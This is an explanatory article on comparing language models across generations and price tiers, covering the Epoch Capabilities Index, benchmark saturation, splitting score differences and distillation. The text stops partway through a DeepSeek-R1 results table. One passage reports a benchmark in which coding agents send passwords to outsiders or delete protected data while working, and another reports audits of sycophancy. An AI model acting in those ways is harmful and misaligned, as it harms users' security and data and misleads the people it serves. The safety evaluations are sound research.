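# Comparing AI models across generations when cheaper distilled and speed-optimised versions are in the sample

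## Background: model families, benchmark scores and the problem of comparison

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release families of large language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT, and researchers compare these models by their test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its September 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) scores 150.0, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) scores 143.6.

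The newest of the three, GPT-5.5 Instant, has the lowest score by a wide margin, but this looks like a decline only if one treats the three models as a single series ordered by date. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 Instant alongside GPT-5.5, for different work, and not as its successor. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) presents the model as the new default for everyone who uses ChatGPT. Toback (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Instant*, describes it as the high-speed, low-latency version of GPT-5.5, in contrast to GPT-5.5 Thinking, which works through a problem before it answers. It clearly beats its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, which was the previous default. OpenAI's figures, which appear in 快科技's *重磅福利！OpenAI官宣：GPT 5.5 Instant明日全民免费* (2026), a Chinese news report, show a rise from 65.4% to 81.2% on AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition), from 78.5% to 85.6% on GPQA (science questions at doctoral level)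 and from 69.2% to 76.0% on MMMU-Pro (questions that involve images).

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that function. A small model has a few billion parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. During training, computers run the model over trillions of tokens and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. The parameters then stay fixed while the model is in use, a stage called inference.

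Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, can be estimated from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the standard approximation of 6 × N × D operations. For each parameter and token, about two operations go into making a prediction and about four into working out the correction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

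Inference needs only the two operations per parameter for the prediction, but it repeats them for every token the model reads or writes. A model with a tenth of the parameters uses roughly a tenth as much computation per token. The length of the answer matters just as much. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of working before a short reply uses far more computation on a question than one that replies at once. A developer who wants cheaper or faster answers can cut the size of the model, the length of its working, or both.

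### Families, tiers and names

A generation is a developer's successive round of models, usually with its own version number, and a tier is a model's place within the generation by size and price. The main full-size model is the flagship. Developers often train the models in lower tiers on the outputs of a larger model, a method called distillation. Prices can differ a hundredfold between tiers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Models* listed GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's *Models overview* listed the same price span, from Claude Fable 5.1 down to Claude Haiku 5.5.

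Families whose members came out on a single day are useful here, since no time passed between one member and the next. Epoch AI's table has several:

| Family and date | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier | Spread in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 70B, 8B (July 2024) | 129.0 | 125.5 | 115.4 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5, mini, nano (August 2025) | 150.0 | 145.9 | 141.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna (July 2026) | 161.1 | 158.9 | 156.2 | 4.9 |

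Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points per year since September 2024. The choice of tier within one family can therefore shift a score by as much as several months of frontier progress, and by nearly a year's worth for Llama 3.1. But the same table also shows progress between generations, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, scoring 156.5, the same as GPT-5.4, the flagship of four months earlier.

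A model's name does not reliably indicate its tier. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship. In September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). Comparing the two Sol models would therefore compare a flagship with a lower-tier model.

A model name does not always refer to one fixed model. Users can request a fixed version, called a snapshot, by its exact identifier, or they can use an alias, which the vendor can point to a new snapshot without the user changing anything. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that every identifier since the Claude 4.6 generation belongs to one snapshot, although the software around the model may still change. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with each release. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated the snapshot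 behind it in June, August, October and November 2026.

Programmers could use GPT-5.5 Instant under this alias. OpenAI updated the model on 28 May, about three weeks after its release, but kept the name (OpenAI, 2026, release notes). Epoch AI's table has a single row for it. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists the Instant model behind the alias at $5 and $30 per million tokens, which is not budget pricing, so the model is distinguished more by its speed than by a low price.

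### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. MMLU, for many years the best-known example, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some of them still get many of its tasks wrong.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level that any model has reached. To measure this on 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the gap's standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes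 small relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means that the gap between first and fifth place was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

The figure of 29 is uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that very large tests would not dominate, and this widens the standard errors considerably. When they tried other settings, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of saturation, though the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

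Developers stop reporting tests once they are saturated, so an older model and a newer one may have no shared test on which to compare them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come with no MMLU score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is an attempt to get round this. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a single equation links every model to every benchmark:

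score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, x is zero and the predicted score is 50%.

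On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, the equation predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150.0. GPT-5.5 is 8.7 points higher, so x is about 1.73 and the predicted score is 85%. GPT-5.5 Instant is 6.4 points below GPT-5, so x is about −1.29 and the predicted score is 22%. If the difficulty were 120 and the slope stayed the same, all three models would score above 99%, less than one percentage point apart. Their capabilities would differ as much as before, but the scores would barely show it because the easier benchmark is saturated.

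A least-squares fit estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The resulting scale is relative. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C_m − D_b unchanged, and therefore each predicted score. Stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale at two points by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the distances between models are meaningful, and even these can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the equation.

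A stronger assumption is that one number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this is false but adopt it for simplicity. It works fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation accounts for an average of 71% of the variation. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The benchmarks Ho and colleagues selected also probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the equation leaves out speed and price.

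Most of GPT-5.5 Instant's selling points would have little effect on its ECI score. OpenAI reports that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law, and it advertises shorter answers and a more natural tone. A user could reasonably value all of these.

The estimates are also uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5 and from 141.6 to 146.2 for GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5 has no interval because its value is fixed by definition. The order of these three models is clear, but the order of neighbouring generations is often uncertain. GPT-5.4's interval, from 154.6 to 158.4, overlaps with that of GPT-5.5. Overlap does not prove that two models are equal, but a gap of about two points is weak evidence on its own that one is better. The ranges can be much wider for small and older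 models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose interval runs from 104.2 to 121.4. A model needs only four benchmark results to enter the index, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it tests frontier models first and covers smaller ones less evenly, so the index is likely to be weakest for the cheaper tiers.

### What can lie behind a difference in score

A confounder is a factor that changes along with the one under study and also affects the result. Akhtar and colleagues found one in their data. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49, and age largely explained the difference. Comparing models by release date can lead to the same mistake, because the kind of model may change too. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, were released twelve days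 apart but are completely different kinds of model.

A score gap between an older and a newer model can come from better training methods or data, a different size, more training compute, distillation, or design choices that give up some accuracy for speed. It can also come from the tokens, attempts and time that the testers allowed, or from a change that the vendor made to a model without renaming it. Ho and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the prompt and on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in repeated steps. Developers can also tune a model to particular benchmarks, in which case its score overstates its general ability.

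Mertens and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes for 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Across all the models, training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. The period of release, their measure of progress shared by the whole field, explained only 3% to 10%, depending on which models they included, so release date is a weak stand-in for the other causes. After they allowed for compute, period and developer, between 32% and 47% of the variation was particular to the individual model. Their data end before GPT-5, so the exact shares may no longer hold.

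Forecasters, policymakers, regulators and safety evaluators still use such comparisons. Ho and colleagues, for example, project scores as far as October 2028. Anthropic included a measure of this type when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, according to the online methodology note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Buyers are affected more directly, since a firm that moves difficult mathematical work from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Instant because the version number is higher should expect worse results, judging by the ECI.

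## What "a newer generation is better" can mean, and how to split a score difference

GPT-5.4 Mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5, and scores 0.67 points lower on ECI. Whether this counts against the newer generation depends on what "better" means. It could mean that the new flagship beats the old one, that each new model beats the old model in its own tier, that a buyer now gets more for the same money, or that the developer now gets more out of the same training compute. These claims are often true together, so they are easy to treat as one, but some can be true while others are false.

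### Four comparisons

Meta's Llama models illustrate this well because Meta publishes their sizes. In Epoch AI's table, the largest Llama 3 model (April 2024, 70 billion parameters) scores 122.6 and the largest Llama 3.1 model (July 2024, 405 billion parameters) scores 129.0, a gain of 6.4 points in three months. But the gain is only 2.9 points between the two generations' 70-billion-parameter models. The newer 8-billion-parameter model scores 1.0 point lower than the older one, though both scores have intervals more than ten points wide, so the true direction of the change is unknown.

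Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs almost six times as much as one with 70 billion if both train on the same amount of text. The comparison at 70 billion is therefore close to an equal-compute comparison, if Meta used similar amounts of text for both models. The gain in that comparison is less than half of the flagship gain.

Which of these figures to use depends on the question. A safety evaluator who wants to know what the best available system can do should compare flagships, and can ignore the fact that some of the gain comes from size. A firm that runs its customer service on a small model should compare small models. Comparing models trained with equal compute is the right way to judge whether a developer's methods have improved. This comparison is the hardest to make, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the parameter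 and token counts of their current models.

Comparing models at equal price is harder than it looks, because vendors publish prices per token, not per finished task. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 engineering problems, such as speeding up a slow but correct program, with two to twelve hours for each. It also ran four of the models with different scaffolds on 25 of the problems and recorded the cost. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 out of 1 at $0.40 per attempt with a lightweight scaffold, and 0.64 at $2.05 with a scaffold that included instructions to keep improving the solution. With the same instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.54 at about $0.07.

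Kimi K2.6 has the higher best score, but a buyer who can spend forty cents per attempt gets a much better result from V4 Flash. Kimi's own costs differed fivefold between scaffolds, mainly because some kept the model working longer, which price lists don't show. An equal-price comparison between generations therefore has to hold the scaffold constant as well as the price, and it will often compare a new lower-tier model with an old flagship.

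### Splitting a difference of −0.67

GPT-5.4 Mini differs from GPT-5 in both generation and tier. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini, so one can look at each difference separately.

| | Flagship | Mini | Effect of moving to mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 145.91 | −4.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 149.33 | −7.16 |
| Effect of moving to GPT-5.4 | +6.49 | +3.42 | |

GPT-5.4 Mini scores 0.67 points lower than GPT-5, and this difference can be split in two ways. If the generation changes first, going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 adds 6.49 points, and going from there to GPT-5.4 Mini subtracts 7.16. If the tier changes first, going from GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini subtracts 4.09 points, and going from there to GPT-5.4 Mini adds 3.42. The gain attributed to the new generation is about half as large when the tier changes first.

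There is no mistake in either calculation. The figures differ because the new generation helped the flagship more than it helped the mini model or, to put the same fact another way, because the mini model fell further behind its flagship. Statisticians call this an interaction. With Y for a model's score, it is

I = Y(GPT-5.4 Mini) − Y(GPT-5.4) − Y(GPT-5 mini) + Y(GPT-5)

= 149.33 − 156.49 − 145.91 + 150.00 = −3.07

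If the generation and tier effects added up, GPT-5.4 Mini would score 150.00 + 6.49 − 4.09 = 152.40. Its actual score is 3.07 points lower, and this shortfall belongs to neither change alone. An analyst who makes the two changes one at a time attributes the shortfall to whichever change comes second.

A common compromise is to average over the two orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its members, and the result carries his name. Here the Shapley split gives the generation (6.49 + 3.42) / 2 = +4.96 points and the tier (−7.16 − 4.09) / 2 = −5.63 points. The two still add up to −0.67, and each has absorbed half of the interaction. This is handy for a summary that has room for only one number per cause. But it is a rule for sharing credit fairly, and nobody has measured a gain of 4.96 points between any two of these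 models. A customer who moves from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 Mini should expect the 3.42. (The same four scores also yield very different slopes over time, depending on which of them one joins with a line.)

The method needs all four models, and often one is missing. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 6.44 points below GPT-5. Changing the generation first splits this into +8.67 for the move to GPT-5.5 and −15.11 for the move to the Instant version. Epoch AI's table has no Instant version of GPT-5, so nobody can use it to calculate the split in the other order or to tell how much of the 15.11 is interaction. Adding causes makes the problem worse. Three causes need eight models and allow six orders, while six causes need 64 models, most of which no developer will ever build.

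An interaction also depends on the scale of the scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Benchmark percentages are not linear in this way. On the invented benchmark from the background section, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the ECI equation predicts 50.0% for GPT-5, 30.6% for GPT-5 mini, 78.5% for GPT-5.4 and 46.7% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The tier gap grows from about 19 percentage points for GPT-5 to about 32 for GPT-5.4. If the difficulty is 140, the predictions are 88.1%, 76.5%, 96.4% and 86.6%, and the gap shrinks from about 12 points to about 10.

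The models' capabilities are the same in both calculations, so when small models appear to be catching up on a nearly saturated benchmark, the gap may be narrowing only because the larger models are close to the maximum score.

Epoch AI's rough conversion, made when the index launched, equates five points with about one doubling of the time horizon. This measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate. If the conversion still held, the flagship's gain of 6.49 points would mean tasks about two and a half times as long, and the mini model's gain of 3.42 points would mean tasks about 1.6 times as long.

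All of these figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the intervals describe each model's position relative to the two anchor models, so differences from GPT-5 can be read directly from the table. GPT-5.4 is between 4.6 and 8.4 points ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Mini is between 2.2 points behind GPT-5 and 1.0 point ahead, so its −0.67 difference is indistinguishable from zero.

The uncertainty in the other quantities can only be estimated roughly here. If the errors of the three remaining models were independent, the 90% interval for the interaction would run from about −6.0 to −0.1, and the two averaged effects would each be uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. The errors are probably not independent, since the models share many benchmarks. A proper interval would come from calculating the interaction in each of the 500 resampled versions of the index that Epoch AI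 uses for its trend intervals. The rough figures still suggest that generation and tier both made a real difference, while the interaction is barely distinguishable from zero. They don't account for any difference in reasoning effort or token budget between the tests.

### No standard allowance for tier

The score gaps between tiers in Epoch AI's table vary far too much to support a standard adjustment. If only a mini model's score is available, adding four or five points to it would not give a reliable comparison with an older flagship.

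| Higher and lower tier | Release | ECI scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 150.0, 145.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini | March 2026 | 156.5, 149.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 161.1, 158.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 145.8, 140.5 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | November, December 2025 | 153.1, 151.7 | 1.3 |
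| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 143.0, 142.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 | July, June 2026 | 161.6, 155.9 | 5.7 |
| Inkling, Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 148.7, 150.2 | −1.4 |

The gap between OpenAI's full model and its Mini version widened by 3.07 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The gap between Google's Pro and Flash models narrowed by 3.99 points from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, because Flash gained 11.2 points while Pro gained 7.2. An analyst who estimated GPT-5.4's score by adding the GPT-5 gap to GPT-5.4 Mini's score would have got 153.4, about three points too low. Adding the Gemini 2.5 gap to Gemini 3 Flash's score would have put Gemini 3 Pro at 157.1, about four points too high. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points per year, each error equals about three months of progress.

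Gemini 3 Flash, a new lower-tier model, scores 5.89 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, the old flagship. The same averaged split as before attributes +9.2 points to the generation and −3.3 to the tier, compared with +5.0 and −5.6 for OpenAI.

The narrowing at Google, however, depends on which versions of the two Gemini 2.5 models are compared, because Google released several of each. The May 2025 versions score 143.0 and 142.3, a gap of 0.7 points, and measured from those, the gap widened slightly by Gemini 3. Calling the gap unstable is therefore safer than saying that Google closed it. OpenAI's gap did not keep widening either, if GPT-5.6 Terra counts as the successor to the mini models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, the flagship gained 4.6 points and the tier below gained 9.5, whereas between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 the flagship had gained more.

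In the oddest case, Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day, and the small model scores higher. Their intervals overlap widely, so the two may well be equally capable. But an allowance based on GPT-5 would put Inkling-Small four points below Inkling, which is unlikely even on a generous reading of the uncertainty.

### How published comparisons handle tier

Researchers who test models on one task seldom have all four scores, and some put different tiers into a single series. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find faults in engineering requirements, the statements that set out what a system must do. Three evaluators agreed on the faults in 13 requirements from a NASA robotics challenge, and each model then tried to find them in 100 separate runs. In order of release, the Claude models' median shares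 of faults found were 3% for Opus 4.1, 13% for Sonnet 4.5, 10% for Opus 4.5, 27% for Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Opus 4.7. Shefa and colleagues conclude from the drop at Opus 4.5, together with larger swings among the GPT models, that progress between generations is non-monotonic, or not always upward.

Opus and Sonnet are different tiers, and each improved at every step. The Opus models found 3%, 10% and then 33% of the faults, and the Sonnet models found 13% and then 27%. The drop from 13% to 10% appears only where the series crosses from Sonnet to Opus, and with about 30 faults in all, it amounts to a single fault.

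The GPT results are better evidence because GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are all main models of their generations. They found 47%, 27%, 40% and 30% of the faults, respectively. GPT-5 also did best of the four on a second set of 20 requirements, and on a combined score that penalises both false alarms and missed faults. The study supports the claim that OpenAI's later flagships did not match GPT-5 on this task with this prompt, but it gives no good reason to think that Claude models failed to improve.

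*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pictures in which people can usually make out a hidden word, animal or face. On average across twelve kinds of picture, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 19.0% of the targets, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 21.9%. Because 2.5 Pro belongs to a different tier, Pu and colleagues treat the 2.93-percentage-point gain from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash as the cleaner comparison between generations.

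That average includes changes more than ten times as large. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 37 points on text with missing strokes and 34 on figures made of coloured dots, and lost 33 on mirrored text. Matching the tier removes one confounder, but "+2.93" alone gives a reader a poor idea of what changed.

Xu and colleagues kept the tier and scaffold fixed for four pairs of older and newer models. Xiaomi's MiMo Pro rose from 0.37 to 0.45, Kimi from 0.40 to 0.46 and MiniMax from 0.24 to 0.27, while Alibaba's Qwen Plus fell from 0.37 to 0.27 between versions 3.5 and 3.6. On the ECI, however, Qwen 3.6 Plus is 2.2 points ahead of its predecessor. So even in a well-matched comparison, the newer model can be worse on long engineering problems and better on a general index, although with three attempts per problem, some of the difference may be chance. The same study found almost no gap between tiers for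 DeepSeek V4, with Flash scoring 0.37 and the much larger Pro 0.38.

Researchers can match the tasks as well as the models. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents do harm while they work, for example by sending passwords to an outsider or deleting protected data. Each of the 212 risky tasks has a harmless twin, which shows whether the model can do that kind of work at all. A more capable model passes more twins, so its safety score covers a different and perhaps harder set of tasks. For each pair of older and newer models, Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the combinations of task and scaffold where both models passed the twin in all four runs.

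This left 812 combinations each for the Qwen pair (Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B) and the GPT pair (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), and 719 for the Opus pair (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8). The newer Qwen model did no harm on 310 combinations where the older one had done some, and the reverse happened on five. For Opus, the counts were 227 and seven. On the combinations where both models of a pair did harm at least once, the share of harmful runs fell from 96% to 76% for Qwen and from 95% to 77% for Opus, but only from 94% to 89% for GPT.

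The Qwen pair is the best match of the three, as both models have 27 billion parameters. The reasoning settings differ in the other two pairs. With one scaffold, Opus 4.6 ran with extended thinking off and Opus 4.8 ran with adaptive thinking. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at low. In an extra test on Opus 4.8, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23% when thinking was turned on, although the randomness setting changed at the same time. That drop is small compared with the gap between the two versions across all scaffolds, where Opus 4.6 did harm in 51% of its runs and Opus 4.8 in 19%.

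Feng and colleagues state that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of training. But the design does support the useful finding that the newer Qwen and Opus systems behaved more safely on work the older ones could already do.

### Whether a generation is only a label

A sceptic could object that version numbers are marketing decisions, and that if they are arbitrary, a "generation effect" of +4.96 points doesn't measure any particular change in the models. OpenAI could have called GPT-5.4 "GPT-6" without changing any parameters. The steps between versions are also very uneven. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's flagship lost 0.4 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then gained 3.7 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

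There is some evidence that version numbers reflect real differences in behaviour. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) reports an audit of 18 models for behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The models filled gaps in short scenarios by choosing among options with hidden scores from 1 to 5. Across four steps between major versions, the newer model showed less of the unwanted behaviour in 26 of 30 comparisons. Steps between point releases, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, showed no such pattern, and the newer model showed less of it in 4 of 8, 4 of 8 and 4 of 6 comparisons.

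The contrast between major steps and point releases is weaker than it looks, because only OpenAI's models clearly show it. Anthropic's major step runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5, and its point release from Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, so both change the tier. For xAI, which makes the Grok models, the count is 4 of 6 on both steps. Google's count is 8 of 8 on its major step, but it has no point release to compare. OpenAI's count is 7 of 8 on the major step from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and 4 of 8 on the point release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

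The 30 comparisons are also not independent, because they come from only four pairs of models and several of the scales measure varieties of sycophancy. The overall difference is in the same direction for all four pairs, which is weak evidence that a major version number reflects a real difference between models.

The sceptic is right that a version number does not identify a cause inside the model. Pu and colleagues point out that version labels do not separate architecture, training data, alignment work and serving configuration. "Generation" in the split above covers everything OpenAI changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 within a tier, and the split cannot show which of those changes mattered.

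Yet a user can switch models. A firm can replace GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.4 Mini and keep its prompts, tools and budget the same. This is an experiment in the ordinary sense. It shows whether results improve, but not which change to the model improved them, and it doesn't guarantee that the next model will bring a similar gain. For the average user of these benchmarks, the +3.42 points are a causal effect of this kind.

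The same goes for tier. "Mini" is a product name, not a parameter count, and the 7.16 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini reflect whatever OpenAI did to make the smaller model cheaper. Size, training and reasoning length could all contribute, and the four scores alone are not enough to separate their effects.

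## Distillation: what a smaller model takes from a larger one

Developers often train their lower-tier models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student's score reflects work that went into both models, but its release date and parameter count apply only to the student.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually comes next and raises its probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They pointed out that a trained model's probabilities for the wrong answers are also informative. For example, an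 image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but still many times its probability of being a carrot.

Such tiny probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a temperature, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even.

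Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. With invented logits, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Student's logits | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
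| Student's probabilities, T = 2 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |

If the training text continues with "Canberra", ordinary training raises the student's logit for that token and lowers the other two equally, because the student gives those two tokens the same probability. Distillation instead uses the loss −Σ p_i ln q_i, where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. At T = 1 this loss is 0.506, and it would fall to 0.441 if the student matched the teacher. The difference of 0.065 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

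Each training step moves a logit in proportion to p_i − q_i, the teacher's probability minus the student's. The logit for "Canberra" therefore rises (a gap of 8.0 percentage points) and the logit for "Tuesday" falls (a gap of −9.1 points). The logit for "Sydney" rises slightly (a gap of 1.1 points), although the answer is wrong, because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. At T = 2, the gap for "Sydney" grows to 3.3 points.

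A higher temperature also shrinks the training signal, roughly in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the distillation loss by T² when they combine it with the ordinary one:

L = (1 − λ) × L_text + λ × T² × L_teacher

The weight λ balances the real text against the teacher. With the T² correction, raising T from 1 to 2 makes the pull on "Sydney" about six times as strong, but only slightly more than doubles the pull on "Canberra".

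Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single parameter that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned enough about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

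Google used the same loss, without a temperature, for the smaller models in *Gemma 2* (2024). Vocabularies are far too large to store every token's probability at every position, so for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) Google kept only k probabilities per token.

### Learning from text and from scored attempts

Outsiders usually see only a teacher's text, but they can train a student on it by the ordinary method. In the Australian example, a teacher that wrote the sentence 100 times at normal randomness would end it with "Canberra" about 87 times and "Sydney" about 12 times. Thinking Machines, which makes Inkling, points out in *On-Policy Distillation* that such samples reproduce the teacher's probabilities on average, so the student has the same target with more noise. If the teacher always writes its likeliest token, however, all 100 sentences end with "Canberra" and the information about "Sydney" is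 lost. *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used training data generated this way, but on some tasks the teacher also wrote out its reasoning. A reasoning trace, the working that comes before an answer, gives a student much more to imitate than the answer does.

A student trained on a teacher's text learns to continue from the teacher's steps, but in use it has to continue from its own. An early mistake can lead it into situations that never came up in training, and further errors then accumulate over a long answer.

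*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a remedy in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher gives feedback on them. In Thinking Machines' version, each token's score is ln p − ln q, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In the example, "Tuesday" scores −1.90, and "Canberra" and "Sydney" both score +0.10. The wrong answer, "Sydney", scores as high as the right one because the method rewards agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is correct.

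Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small Qwen model treated as plain arithmetic. A much larger Qwen model gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

Researchers have extended the method in two directions. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers teachers whose probabilities are hidden, so the feedback has to come from their written answers. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves the scoring to mid-training, an earlier stage than usual, and uses attempts of up to 512 tokens with 16 candidate tokens at each position.

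### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1, a reasoning model, and six smaller students. It made these by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples generated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an unusually direct test of what distillation adds. DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one of the students, and trained it for more than 10,000 steps using only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

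| Score in % | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
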